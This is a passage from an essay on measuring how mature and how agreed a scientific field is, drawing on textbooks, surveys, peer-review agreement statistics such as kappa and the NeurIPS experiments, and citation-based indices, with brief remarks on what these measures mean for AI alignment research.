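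These books taught much the same theory for centuries. Teachers also largely agreed on how to work through standard cases. A fever was hot, for instance, so the physician prescribed something cooling or let blood. An observer in 1400 who checked for all four properties would have found them, at least in the basic theory, and concluded that medicine had a settled core. The observer would have been right, since a field can be mature without its theory being true, but would not have learned whether bloodletting cured fevers.

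Phrenology is a more recent and in some ways more awkward example, because it looked so much like a new science. Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall began teaching that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull shows how large each organ is. His former assistant Johann Spurzheim revised the scheme, and the Edinburgh lawyer George Combe turned it into a textbook, *A System of Phrenology*, which went through several editions from 1825. The book describes where each organ lies and what it does, with examples of heads in which it was large or small. The phrenologists also had a society in Edinburgh and a journal that lasted more than 20 years.

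The textbooks didn't agree completely. Gall had counted 27 organs, while Spurzheim and Combe counted more than 30. But a phrenology student could have taken an exam with definite right answers. If asked for the organ of sexual love, she would have named the cerebellum, at the back of the skull, as Gall had taught. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed the cerebellum from living animals and found that they could no longer coordinate their movements. Phrenologists mostly questioned the value of such experiments and went on teaching the same answer.

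Flourens's experiment shows what is missing from the fourth property. In mechanics, a student who calculates how long a stone takes to fall can drop one and time it, so teachers have a reason beyond the book to accept the answer. Combe's readers could in principle have tested their answers too, by measuring many heads without knowing anything about the people. But his textbook taught them to read character from a head and to explain away the cases that didn't fit, for instance by claiming that another organ had counteracted an unusually large one. A textbook is much better evidence of knowledge if its exercises include ways to find out that the book is wrong.

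Astrology also shows how an exercise can be partly sound. William Lilly's *Christian Astrology*, a large English textbook of 1647, contains worked examples, including one in which Lilly used a chart to look for his stolen fish. Competent astrologers would have agreed about where the planets were, because astronomy supplied that part of the calculation. Lilly's interpretation of the chart had no such support.

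These cases show that a textbook, even a well-organised one in its fifth edition, can't be strong evidence that a field's claims are true. Textbooks can still be some sign of maturity, because many abandoned doctrines probably had none of this quality, though nobody seems to have counted how many did.

### Textbooks that helped to make a consensus

In Kuhn's usual account, a paradigm triumphs and the textbooks follow. Dmitri Mendeleev's *Principles of Chemistry* reversed part of this order. Mendeleev began teaching general chemistry at St Petersburg University in 1867 and wrote the book because he found no suitable Russian textbook. He had finished the first volume by the beginning of 1869. The historian Michael Gordin has pointed out that it covered only eight elements in detail, leaving 55 of the 63 then known for the second volume.

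Mendeleev couldn't give each of the remaining elements as much space as those in the first volume of his textbook, and he needed a principle for deciding which came next. The first volume had ended with the halogens, such as chlorine, and he planned to continue with the alkali metals, such as sodium. When he compared the two groups by atomic weight, he saw that the differences between corresponding members were fairly regular. He extended the comparison to other elements and arrived at his first periodic table. Bensaude-Vincent has used this case to argue that textbook authors can create knowledge as well as transmit it.

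But the book depended on an earlier agreement. At a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860, which Mendeleev attended, Stanislao Cannizzaro made a strong case for a consistent set of atomic weights, and chemists gradually adopted it. A table ordered by weight would have been hard to construct while they were using several incompatible sets. The book also did not convince other chemists by itself. The historian Stephen Brush examined British and American chemistry textbooks and journals and found that they gave the periodic law little attention until chemists discovered elements Mendeleev had predicted, starting with gallium in 1875. By about 1890 the law was a normal part of the textbooks.

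Textbooks became stronger evidence of consensus on Mendeleev's periodic system between 1871 and 1890. In 1871 his textbook showed what one chemist in St Petersburg thought. By 1890 many authors in different countries were using his system, and they had an independent reason to, because newly discovered elements had roughly the properties he had predicted. A textbook using the system existed at both dates, so checking only whether one existed would have missed this change.

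Paul Samuelson's *Economics* is a less clear case. When it appeared in 1948, economists were still arguing about John Maynard Keynes's theory that an economy can remain stuck with high unemployment because people spend too little. Samuelson gave beginners a simple diagram of how total spending determines national income, and combined it with the older theory of prices. In the 1955 third edition he called this combination the "neoclassical synthesis". He argued that if governments used Keynes's methods to keep employment high, the older theory would apply again. Millions of students bought the book, some became economics professors, and other authors copied its structure.

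Kuhn noticed around 1960 that economists argued less than other social scientists about whether their field was a science. He wondered whether this was because they knew what science was or because they agreed about economics. Samuelson's textbook probably contributed to that agreement, but its authority didn't keep economists from questioning the synthesis it taught when inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. They divided again over how to explain this, though introductory textbooks kept the theory of supply and demand and much of Keynes's theory.

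Some other material in Samuelson's textbook also stayed in longer than it should have. The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart have traced how he treated Soviet economic growth. In the 1961 edition, he thought Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984. The 1980 edition still contained a similar forecast, but the earliest date was now 2002. A reader comparing the tables of contents would have counted the topic as stable, although the prediction had been failing for 20 years.

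Samuelson's success shows that a textbook can produce agreement among people who would otherwise have learned from different schools of thought. It is less clear whether they agreed because of the evidence or because they had read the same book. Mendeleev's readers could check his periodic table against the discovery of gallium, an element he had predicted, whereas the economic growth of the 1950s and 1960s was compatible with Samuelson's theory and with several others.

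### Mature research without a textbook

The lack of a textbook can also mislead, because a field can have a paradigm without one. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, textbooks became popular only early in the nineteenth century. Before that, researchers learned from classics such as Newton's *Opticks*, Franklin's book on electricity and Lavoisier's on chemistry. Eighteenth-century electricians had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense but no modern textbook. This is presumably why Kuhn added "or their equivalent" to his claim. The phrase makes the claim easier to defend but harder to test, since a field without textbooks usually has something that might count as an equivalent.

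New specialties in old sciences often have no textbook either. Kaiser's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) traces how physicists learned to use Feynman diagrams, the line drawings Richard Feynman introduced in the late 1940s to keep track of calculations about colliding particles. At first they learned mostly from each other. Young theorists who had spent time with Freeman Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton took the method to their next jobs and taught it there, often using unpublished lecture notes. By the time textbooks were published, different groups had adapted the diagrams to different purposes.

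These physicists were not doing immature science. They had all learned quantum mechanics and relativity before they saw a diagram, so they could check a new calculation against a great deal of settled theory. Researchers in a young field such as AI alignment might also share methods through code and personal contact before anyone writes a textbook, but they may not have as much settled theory to check their work against. A missing textbook is therefore weaker evidence of immaturity when students arrive already trained in settled theory.

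### Counting shared terms in psychology textbooks

In *Introductory Textbooks and Psychology's Core Concepts* (2000), Zechmeister and Zechmeister compared the glossaries of ten full-length introductory psychology textbooks to see how much they overlapped. Of about 2,500 terms, only 64 (less than 3 percent) met their criterion for the common core, which was to appear in all ten glossaries. Roughly half of the terms appeared in just one.

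This sounds like a field whose teachers can't agree on what psychology is, but the counting rule accounts for much of the result. Suppose that psychology has a core of terms that everyone considers essential, and that each author, for one reason or another, includes any given core term in the glossary 90 percent of the time. If the omissions are independent, the chance that a core term appears in all ten glossaries is

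0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Zechmeister and Zechmeister found 64 terms that appeared in all ten textbooks. If each book independently includes a given core term 90 percent of the time, the term has about a 0.35 chance of appearing in all ten, and the 64 terms would fit a core of about 180. At 80 percent, the chance falls to about 0.11, and the same 64 terms would fit a core of about 600. Both percentages are invented, and real omissions are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows that the number of terms in all ten books is a very poor estimate of the size of the core.

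The percentage is even less reliable. Each additional book can only shorten the list of shared terms and lengthen the total list, so the overlap falls as the sample grows, even if psychologists agree no less than before. Griggs, Bujak-Johnson and Proctor (2004) later repeated the exercise with more textbooks and no longer required a core term to appear in every book. That is a more sensible way to look for a core, though any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

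Authors also leave terms out of glossaries for many reasons other than disagreement. One author defines "short-term memory" while another prefers "working memory". One thinks "brain" needs no definition, and another gives separate entries to a dozen parts of it. Long glossaries contain rare terms that an author added out of personal interest. Two textbooks could have very different glossaries even if their authors agreed on every question about psychology.

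Griggs and Marek (2001) found much more similarity when they compared whole chapters. Most introductory psychology textbooks had chapters on the same subjects, such as memory, learning and personality, in roughly the same order, although they varied in length, in the research they cited and in their key terms. But shared chapter titles are weak evidence of consensus, because psychologists who disagree completely about personality can all accept that a textbook needs a chapter on it, and publishers have an interest in keeping the chapters where teachers expect them.

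Shared glossary terms probably understate agreement in psychology, and shared chapter titles overstate it. A more informative test would be to take the claims that one textbook presents as established and check whether other textbooks support, dispute or omit them. This would distinguish disagreement from an author's choice to leave something out, whereas a glossary count treats both as missing terms.

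The psychology studies also lack a comparison group. Ten introductory biology textbooks might share only a small percentage of their terms because their vocabularies are so large, and few people would conclude that biologists disagree about the basics. Cole compared disciplines by the works their textbooks cite. Without a similar comparison of glossaries, we can't tell from a figure of 3 percent whether psychology is less mature than any other science.

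## Agreement among scientists in surveys and peer review

The glossary studies covered only psychology, but sociologists who study agreement among researchers have mostly compared several fields. They have asked scientists how much they agree with one another and checked how often referees give the same verdict on a paper or grant proposal. Physicists and chemists report more agreement about what to teach than sociologists do, but physics referees may disagree about new research about as much as referees in other fields.

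### Asking scientists how far they agree

In 1972 Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published a survey of professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. According to *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (Pfeffer, 1993), they asked people to rank seven fields (the four surveyed plus biology, economics and psychology) by how much consensus each had on laws, theory and methods. People in different fields gave similar rankings. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) reports that both physicists and sociologists put physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom.

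The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because a chemist who ranks sociology is mostly reporting its reputation, and she could share everyone else's mistakes about it. Lodahl and Gordon's questions about teaching are more useful because people know their own departments. Social scientists reported less agreement than physical scientists about what courses should contain and what a graduate degree should require. Physical scientists also wanted, and used, more graduate assistants, presumably because it is easier to give a student part of a project when everyone knows what finished work looks like.

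Other researchers looked for signs of agreement in how departments run. One sign was the length of the longest chain of courses in which each is a prerequisite for the next. A physics department can require mechanics before quantum mechanics, and quantum mechanics before particle physics, only if its members agree on what the earlier courses should teach. Pfeffer and a colleague combined chain length with measures of how briefly people in a field can explain their work. The resulting scale had a correlation above 0.8 with Lodahl and Gordon's ranking, but the comparison covered only seven fields. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97.

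Pfeffer also reports that department heads lose or leave their posts sooner in fields with less consensus, which he attributes to conflict. But the physical sciences had much more money, even after Lodahl and Gordon allowed for the size and quality of departments, and people with enough money have less to fight about. Pfeffer thinks the money is partly a result of consensus, since funders can be more certain of what they will get. That may be right, but it makes the effects of consensus and money hard to separate.

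### Codification

In a 1972 essay on age in science, the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton suggested that fields differ because some are more codified than others. They defined codification as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations" (quoted in Oromaner, 1981, *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*). A physics student can derive the motion of planets, pendulums and cannonballs from a few equations, while a student of the causes of divorce has to learn the findings more or less one at a time.

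A codified theory can be compact and still have opponents, but codification should make agreement easier to reach. If the parts of a theory depend on each other, a result that contradicts one part casts doubt on the rest, so people notice it and try to settle the matter.

Zuckerman and Merton drew a testable prediction from this. In codified fields, young scientists should be able to make important contributions early, because theory saves them years of reading. In less codified fields, experience should count for more. Real contributions are also harder to recognise in such fields, so readers should rely more on the author's reputation, which puts young authors at a further disadvantage.

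In 1979 Stephen Cole found little support for the prediction when he examined citations to work by academic scientists in chemistry, geology, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Across all six fields, scientists under 35 averaged 7.5 citations, those aged 40 to 44 averaged 9.1, and those in their fifties averaged 5.7. Young psychologists were about as likely to make important discoveries as young physicists and chemists, and Cole found no significant difference between physicists and sociologists in the age of their first significant contribution.

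Oromaner objects that citations are a poor measure of important work. He cites a study of theoretical papers in high-energy physics in which about two-fifths of the references were perfunctory, meaning the reader did not need them to understand the paper. Even if Cole's measure is good enough, his result doesn't show that physics and sociology are equally codified, because codification may have little effect on the age at which people do their best work.

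### What journal rejection rates measure

Zuckerman and Merton had compared journals' rejection rates in an earlier paper, *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* (1971). They wrote to the editors of 117 journals and got usable figures for 1967 from 83. The fields below are a selection.

| Field | Mean rejection rate | Number of journals |
|---|---|---|
| History | 90% | 3 |
| Political science | 84% | 2 |
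| Sociology | 78% | 14 |
| Economics | 69% | 4 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 50% | 5 |
| Chemistry | 31% | 5 |
| Biological sciences | 29% | 12 |
| Physics | 24% | 12 |

Some of these averages rest on very few journals, but the same pattern appeared within disciplines. *American Anthropologist*, which mostly published work on society and culture, rejected 65 percent of papers, while the *American Journal of Physical Anthropology* rejected 30 percent. The editor of a chemical physics journal reported rejecting 75 percent, but when Zuckerman and Merton asked about this apparent exception, he discovered that he had sent them his acceptance rate by mistake.

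Zuckerman and Merton explained the pattern partly by agreement on standards. If authors and editors share an idea of what a competent paper looks like, authors will submit few papers that have no chance of acceptance. An editor who rejected nine papers in ten said that about 40 percent of submissions were too hopeless for any learned journal to publish. Journals with low rejection rates seemed to receive far fewer such papers, although the only evidence for this was editors' impressions.

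Mathematics doesn't fit this explanation very well. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof at least as firmly as physicists agree about what counts as an experiment, yet mathematics journals rejected twice the share of papers that physics journals did, so a high rejection rate must sometimes have a cause other than disagreement.

Zuckerman and Merton suggested two reasons why physics journals rejected a smaller share of papers than journals in the humanities and social sciences. The first was that physics journals had more space. Between 1950 and 1965, the number of pages that *The Physical Review* and its offshoot for short reports published each year more than quadrupled, while membership of the American Physical Society grew 2.4 times. The American Sociological Association's membership grew two and a half times, but its official journal stayed about the same length. The second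 reason was that physics editors tended to accept a paper when in doubt, while editors in the humanities and social sciences tended to reject it.

The second cause could have a large effect. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each of two referees favours half the papers and that they agree on 75 percent of them. Both will favour 37.5 percent, both will oppose 37.5 percent, and they will split on the remaining 25 percent. An editor who publishes the split papers will reject 37.5 percent of submissions, and one who turns them down will reject 62.5 percent. This 25-point difference is nearly half the gap in rejection rates between physics and sociology, even though the referees agree equally often under both editors.

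In 1988 the sociologist Lowell Hargens used figures for 30 journals over many years to test whether a lack of space explains why journals in some disciplines reject more papers than others. If editors reject papers because they lack room, rejection rates should rise when more papers arrive. But submissions changed a great deal and rejection rates hardly moved. Hargens concluded, in words Pfeffer quotes, that "space shortages affect journals' backlogs rather than their rejection rates". He thought the difference between disciplines came from consensus, and he found that referees also took less time in fields with more consensus.

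Hargens's data are good evidence against the explanation that journals reject papers for lack of space. They are much weaker evidence for the explanation from consensus, because an editor who always rejects doubtful papers would also produce a stable rejection rate. Cole made roughly this reply in a comment printed with Cicchetti's *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (1993). He still thought space played some part, but he thought the most important cause was a difference in norms, since natural scientists would rather publish a weak paper than miss a good one, while social scientists have the opposite preference.

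Cole cites a study of physicists in England, all of whom said that the vast majority of papers in the journals they read were of poor quality or little significance. If Cole is right, a low rejection rate at physics journals doesn't show that physicists admire each other's work.

### Correcting agreement for chance

A more direct approach is to give the same paper to two referees and see whether they agree. The percentage of papers on which they give the same verdict is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two referees who each reject 99 percent of papers at random will agree about 98 percent of the time.

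The usual correction is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the referees would agree if each rejected as many submissions as they actually did but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 if the referees always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two referees agree on 75 percent of papers. If each rejects 80 percent, then by chance both would reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance agreement is 68 percent. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If each rejects half, chance agreement is 50 percent, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. So 75 percent agreement is weak in the first case and moderate in the second.

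Correcting for chance agreement reverses the order of the two fields that Zuckerman and Merton mention in a footnote. For 1,572 papers submitted to two biomedical journals, referees agreed 75 percent of the time, when chance would have given 62 percent. For 193 pairs of judgements at a sociology journal, they agreed 72.5 percent of the time, when chance would have given 53.9 percent. The biomedical referees agreed more often, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.40 for the sociologists.

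The footnote also covers 172 papers that two referees had judged for *The Physical Review* between 1948 and 1956. The referees fully disagreed on only five, so they agreed on 97 percent. Zuckerman and Merton give no figure for chance agreement here, and kappa depends heavily on it. Kappa would be about 0.9 if each referee recommended accepting 80 percent of the papers, but about 0.26 if each recommended accepting 98 percent. The journal published about 80 percent of single-author papers, but its editors decided most of them without outside referees, so we can't infer from that rate how often the referees recommended acceptance.

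Kappa also has a problem that matters a lot for comparing fields. How far referees agree depends on how much the papers differ in quality as well as on how far the referees share standards. For scores, a simple version is

correlation between referees = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance in quality between papers and E is the variance that comes from referees' differing tastes and mistakes. Imagine that referees in two fields are equally consistent, with E = 1 in both. In the first field authors send in everything from excellent papers to hopeless ones, and V = 1, so the correlation is 0.5. In the second field authors have learned what referees want and don't bother to submit bad papers, so V is only 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.2.

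A field could therefore show less agreement between referees because its members agree about standards. If Zuckerman and Merton were right about the hopeless manuscripts, sociology referees had many easy cases to agree on, so their higher kappa is weak evidence about whether sociologists share standards for competent work.

### The second review of National Science Foundation proposals

The best-known test of agreement on new research used grant proposals. In *Science* in 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported how new reviewers judged 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on. Fifty proposals came from each of three fields, chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. The NSF had funded half of the 150.

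The new reviewers' scores would have reversed about a quarter of the NSF's decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by flipping a coin. The study concluded that whether a proposal gets funded depends to a significant extent on which reviewers happen to read it, and it found no sign of bias in how the NSF had chosen its reviewers.

Counting reversals can make disagreement between panels seem greater than it is. When half the proposals are funded, agreement on three-quarters of them gives a kappa of 0.50, as in the second case in the example above. Many proposals also sit close to the line between funding and rejection, where a tiny change in score can reverse the decision. If the two panels' scores follow a bell curve and each panel funds its top half, the share of reversals is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the panels' scores. A reversal rate of one-quarter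 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which most people would call fairly good agreement.

Individual reviewers agree with each other much less than panels do, because averaging the scores within a panel cancels some of the reviewers' differences. If each panel had four reviewers, a correlation of 0.7 between panels would imply a correlation of about 0.38 between individual reviewers. The same data can therefore support both the claim that reviewers disagree a lot and the claim that the system works tolerably well.

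Physicists agreed with one another no more than economists did, which was the important result for comparing fields. In his comment on Cicchetti, Cole wanted the NSF to respond by admitting publicly that many rejected proposals are as worthy of funding as many accepted ones, and by setting up an appeals procedure that would award grants to some rejected proposals. He didn't think adding reviewers would solve the problem. It would give a better estimate of the average opinion in the field, but a good but unusual idea might still get a low average rating.

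### Cole's two-part answer

Cole (1983), in *The Hierarchy of the sciences?*, brought together seven years of such comparisons and drew one conclusion about the core and another about the research frontier.

He found a real difference in the core of settled knowledge. As Fanelli and Glänzel summarise it, this core is larger and more solid in physics and similar fields, as their consistent university textbooks show. Physics and chemistry textbooks mostly teach old results, and a book from the 1950s covers much the same ground as one from the 1970s. Social science textbooks relied more on recent work, according to Wikipedia's *Hard and soft science*.

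Cole compared fields at the research frontier by how reviewers rated NSF proposals, how citations were distributed and several other measures. He found little difference between fields at opposite ends of the supposed hierarchy of the sciences, and concluded that the hierarchy was at least partly a myth.

Physicists can agree on the core of their field and still disagree about which proposals to fund. Knowing mechanics and electromagnetism helps a physicist reject a proposal for a perpetual-motion machine, but it isn't enough for her to judge whether an experiment on an unfamiliar material is worth three years of funding. Physicists send the NSF proposals of the second kind. The settled core rules out many bad ideas before anyone writes them down, so reviewers spend their time on the ideas that remain.

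Differences in subject matter weaken the textbook comparison. A sociology textbook needs recent studies of divorce or unemployment partly because divorce and unemployment have changed, while falling bodies behave as they did in 1950. Some of the turnover in social science textbooks would therefore occur even if sociologists agreed about everything. The age of the works a textbook cites would be better evidence if one could exclude the passages that only report current facts.

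Cole's claim about the frontier is more doubtful. Fanelli and Glänzel complain that most studies of this kind compare one or two natural sciences with one or two social sciences, and use small samples from a handful of journals or specialties. The second NSF review has this problem. Its only social science was economics, and Lodahl and Gordon's respondents would have expected economists to agree more than sociologists. Fanelli and Glänzel also report that a later review, which pooled Cole's results with others, did find a straightforward hierarchy.

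Cole inferred from similar levels of disagreement that physicists and social scientists share standards to a similar degree. Because of the effect of uneven quality described above, that follows only if the quality of proposals varied as much in one field as in the other. If physicists are better at knowing which proposals will fail, quality probably varied less in physics. The frontier seems likely to be less orderly in every science than its textbooks suggest, but reviewer agreement can't show whether it is equally disorderly in physics and sociology.

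In his comment on Cicchetti, Cole cited physics for support. Cicchetti quoted a statement by the editors of *Physical Review Letters*, a selective journal for short reports, that two referees agree on acceptance or rejection for only 10 to 15 percent of submissions. Two referees choosing at random between accepting and rejecting would agree about half the time, so many referees must have given some other answer, such as asking for changes. The figure is therefore hard to compare with the 97 percent for *The Physical Review*, where Zuckerman and Merton counted only full disagreements. Cicchetti predicted that a proper study of *Physical Review Letters* would find agreement as low as in other general journals.

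### Two experiments at a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so their refereeing can be tested on a large scale. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees without telling the referees which papers they were. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. Each was supposed to accept 22.5 percent, so they would have agreed on about 65 percent of papers by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.26. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, compared with 77.5 percent if both had chosen at random.

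Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the experiment, checked in 2021 how many citations the papers had received. Referees' scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers, but had some correlation among the rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the referees had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is roughly what we would expect if researchers agree on what counts as competent work but not on what is important.

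In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23 percent, which gives a kappa of about 0.35. The organisers also estimated that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary. If that holds elsewhere, journals that reject 80 or 90 percent of submissions are making their decisions more arbitrary.

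NeurIPS received about 1,700 papers in 2014, about 9,000 in 2021 and more than 20,000 in 2025, so neither the 2014 nor the 2021 experiment shows how consistent its refereeing is today.

Still, they are useful evidence about what low agreement means. In 2014 and 2021 machine learning was improving quickly by almost any measure, and its researchers largely used the same methods and software and tested their systems on the same data. Yet referees disagreed on half the accepted papers. Many AI alignment researchers submit to the same conferences. If referees disagreed this much about their papers, that alone would be no reason to think alignment less mature than the rest of machine learning.

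### Collins on rapid discovery

If physicists disagree about new work as much as Cole thought, it is puzzling that they end up with so much more settled knowledge. The sociologist Randall Collins offered an explanation in a 1994 paper on why the social sciences won't become "high-consensus, rapid-discovery science". Kuhn had argued that consensus makes fast progress possible, and Collins argued that fast progress also produces consensus.

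As Evans and colleagues present his argument, new technology allowed natural scientists to observe things nobody had observed before. Their colleagues valued such discoveries highly and paid little attention to anyone who kept contesting the old ones. Ambitious scientists therefore stopped arguing about the past and looked for something new, and agreement formed on the earlier findings. With fewer disputes to distract them, they made discoveries even faster.

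In 1610, Galileo reported four moons of Jupiter. An astronomer with a good telescope would clearly have done more for their career by spending a year observing Saturn than by disputing whether the moons were real. Within a few years, so many people had seen the moons that there was little left to dispute.

Collins thought that social scientists had plenty of data and statistics but lacked families of instruments in which each new version reveals phenomena that the previous one couldn't. So they had more to gain from reinterpreting or attacking earlier work, and their disputes lasted longer.

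The theory would explain both parts of Cole's conclusion. Scientists in different fields may disagree equally about this year's papers but take different lengths of time to reach agreement. Studies of referees would not detect this difference, because they record opinions only once, before publication. A better test would follow disputed claims for ten or twenty years and measure the share settled in each field. Some researchers have since tried to trace particular disputes through citations.

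Mathematics is an awkward case for Collins, since mathematicians reached firm agreement long before computers and with hardly any equipment. He later treated techniques for manipulating equations as a kind of technology, which is reasonable but stretches the idea a good deal. The direction of cause is also hard to establish, because governments are more willing to pay for a telescope or an accelerator when the scientists who want it agree on its purpose. The equipment may therefore be partly a result of consensus.

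Agreement that forms in this way is also slightly worrying. People may have stopped disputing a claim because the evidence was overwhelming or because they could get more credit for working on something else, and a survey would show the same consensus in either case.

### Agreement between results

These studies all measure agreement between people. In 1987 the statistician Larry Hedges instead compared how well experimental results agree with each other. Researchers can disagree about what consistent results mean, or agree on a theory while their measurements conflict.

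Hedges took 13 reviews of repeated measurements in particle physics, of quantities such as the mass or lifetime of a particle, and 13 reviews of repeated studies in psychology and related fields. For each he asked whether the results differed by more than their stated errors would lead one to expect. One way to measure this is the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge. For k results x₁, …, xₖ with standard errors s₁, …, sₖ and weighted average x̄, it is

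[(x₁ − x̄)²/s₁² + … + (xₖ − x̄)²/sₖ²] / (k − 1).

If the stated errors account for all the differences between results, the ratio should be about 1. Hedges found that it averaged a little over 2 in both groups. By this standard, results in particle physics were not much more consistent than results in psychology.

Two fields can have the same Birge ratio even when one measures far more precisely, because the ratio compares disagreements with the errors that researchers claim, and physicists claim much smaller errors relative to what they measure. If two teams measure a particle's mass as 100.0 and 100.2, each with an error of 0.1, the Birge ratio is 2. If two teams of psychologists measure the effect of a therapy as 0.2 and 0.5, each with an error of 0.15, the ratio is also 2. But the physicists' values differ by only 0.2 percent, while one team of psychologists estimates an effect 2.5 times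 as large as the other's.

Hedges's comparison therefore shows that physicists underestimate their errors about as much as psychologists do, but not that the two groups know their subjects equally well. He presented the 26 reviews as examples, not as a representative sample, so even the similarity in the ratios might not hold for physics and psychology as a whole.

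## Agreement measured from the text and references of papers

Surveys and refereeing studies need the cooperation of scientists and editors, so most have covered only a few fields. Papers exist in every field, and for more than fifty years researchers have searched them for signs of agreement, such as how old the cited works are, how varied the vocabulary is and how often authors write that somebody else is wrong. Most of these measures separate the physical sciences from the social sciences roughly as their reputations would suggest. It is much less clear that agreement causes the difference, and some of the measures would badly mislead anyone who applied them to a young field.

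### Price's index

The best-known measure is Price's index, the share of a paper's references that are under five years old. If 24 of a paper's 40 references are under five years old, its index is 60 percent. Derek de Solla Price thought that scientists in hard fields build mainly on very recent work. If they settle each question quickly, they can cite the latest results without going back to older ones.

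The index matched the reputations of fields well. But Evans and colleagues report that in 1976 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich traced Price's results to differences in how fast literatures were growing. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a literature doubles every T years, and authors pick their references at random from everything in it. The share of references under five years old is then

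1 − 2^(−5/T).

If the literature doubles every 13 years, close to Price's estimate of 13.5 years for scientific papers, the index is 23 percent. If it doubles every two years, the index is 82 percent, even though authors still don't prefer to cite new work.

Real authors do prefer newer work. Suppose they become half as likely to cite a paper with every H years of its age. The index becomes

1 − 2^(−5/T − 5/H).

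Only H depends on how quickly researchers move on from old results. Suppose an old field doubles every 13 years and has an index of 50 percent, while a new field doubles every two years and has an index of 85 percent. H is then about 8 years in the old field and 21 in the new one. The new field has a much higher index, but its researchers have a weaker preference for recent work.

Historical data fit the growth objection well. In *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007) tracked the references in scientific and medical papers from 1900 to 2004. References got older during both world wars, when scientists published fewer new papers, and again after the 1970s, as growth in publishing slowed. In the natural sciences and engineering, the median age of cited work rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004. The average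 age of cited papers roughly followed the average age of all papers, as it would if authors chose references at random.

Egghe (2010) proved that Price's index falls over time in a simple model of exponential growth, so the long decline needs no special explanation. The effect is easiest to see in a new field. Four years after the field begins, all its papers are under five years old, so researchers can't cite older ones from within it. If the field's literature doubles every 13 years and researchers cite papers from it at random, the index will be 57 percent after ten years and 25 percent after fifty.

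It is also unclear whether young or old references indicate maturity. Price associated young references with hard science, but Larivière and colleagues suggested that the ageing of references means that science has entered a period of normal science. Both readings are plausible, which is a problem because either a high or a low index can then support the claim that a field is mature.

The age of a field's references also depends on how researchers publish. The papers astronomers cited had been getting older since about 1970, but they started getting newer in 1991, when physicists opened an online archive for papers that journals had not yet published. The same thing happened in nuclear and particle physics a few years later. The change in astronomy probably happened because astronomers could read each other's papers sooner, not because they agreed more.

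Another early measure was the share of a journal's page area taken up by graphs. *Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Smith, Best and colleagues, 2000) used it on the theory that a graph packs agreed knowledge into a small space. *Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy* (Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp, 2006) reports that the use of graphs rises linearly with the hardness of disciplines. But graphs need numerical data as well as agreement, and a mathematician can publish an undisputed proof without a graph. Evans and colleagues add that page area is becoming hard to measure as journals move online and put figures behind links.

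### Nine measures in twelve disciplines

To avoid the small samples of earlier studies, Fanelli and Glänzel took 28,893 papers from 12 disciplines, ranging from mathematics and space science to the humanities. They used papers published in January 2012 or in a journal's first issue of that year, and measured nine properties that earlier researchers had linked to consensus.

| Measure | Expected with more consensus | Reason | Another possible cause |
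|---|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | More | Teams need agreed aims and methods | More funding |
| Length of article | Shorter | Less to introduce and justify | Page limits |
| Number of references | Fewer | Fewer claims need support | Citation customs |
| Share of books among references | Lower | Questions are simple enough for an article | Tradition |
| Price's index | Higher | Disputes end sooner | Growth of the literature |
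| Variety of sources cited | Lower | Researchers concentrate on fewer problems | Narrower subject category |
| Words in title per page of article | More | Questions are specific | Shorter articles |
| First person in abstract | Rarer | Fewer appeals to opinion | Journal style |
| References shared with other papers | Many, but with few papers | Work clusters around defined problems | Narrower subject category |

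Fanelli and Glänzel considered shared references perhaps the most direct sign of consensus. If two authors cite the same ten works, they probably learned the same things and think the same earlier results matter. Authors who publish in the same month have had little chance to copy references from each other's papers, so Fanelli and Glänzel compared papers that came out at almost the same time.

The biological sciences were the main test of the hierarchy. Fanelli and Glänzel split them into a harder group, which included molecular biology, and a softer group, which included ecology and the study of plants and animals. Apart from three minor exceptions, every measure placed both groups between the physical and social sciences, with the harder group closer to physics.

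One exception was the number of authors, which was highest on average in the harder biological sciences, although the very largest teams were in the physical sciences. We would expect this if funding affects team size, because molecular biology is well funded. The other exceptions were in pronoun use. The use of "I" changed abruptly between the natural and social sciences, and biologists' use of "we" was closer to that of social scientists than the hierarchy predicts. Fanelli and Glänzel had already named pronouns as the measure with the weakest link to consensus.

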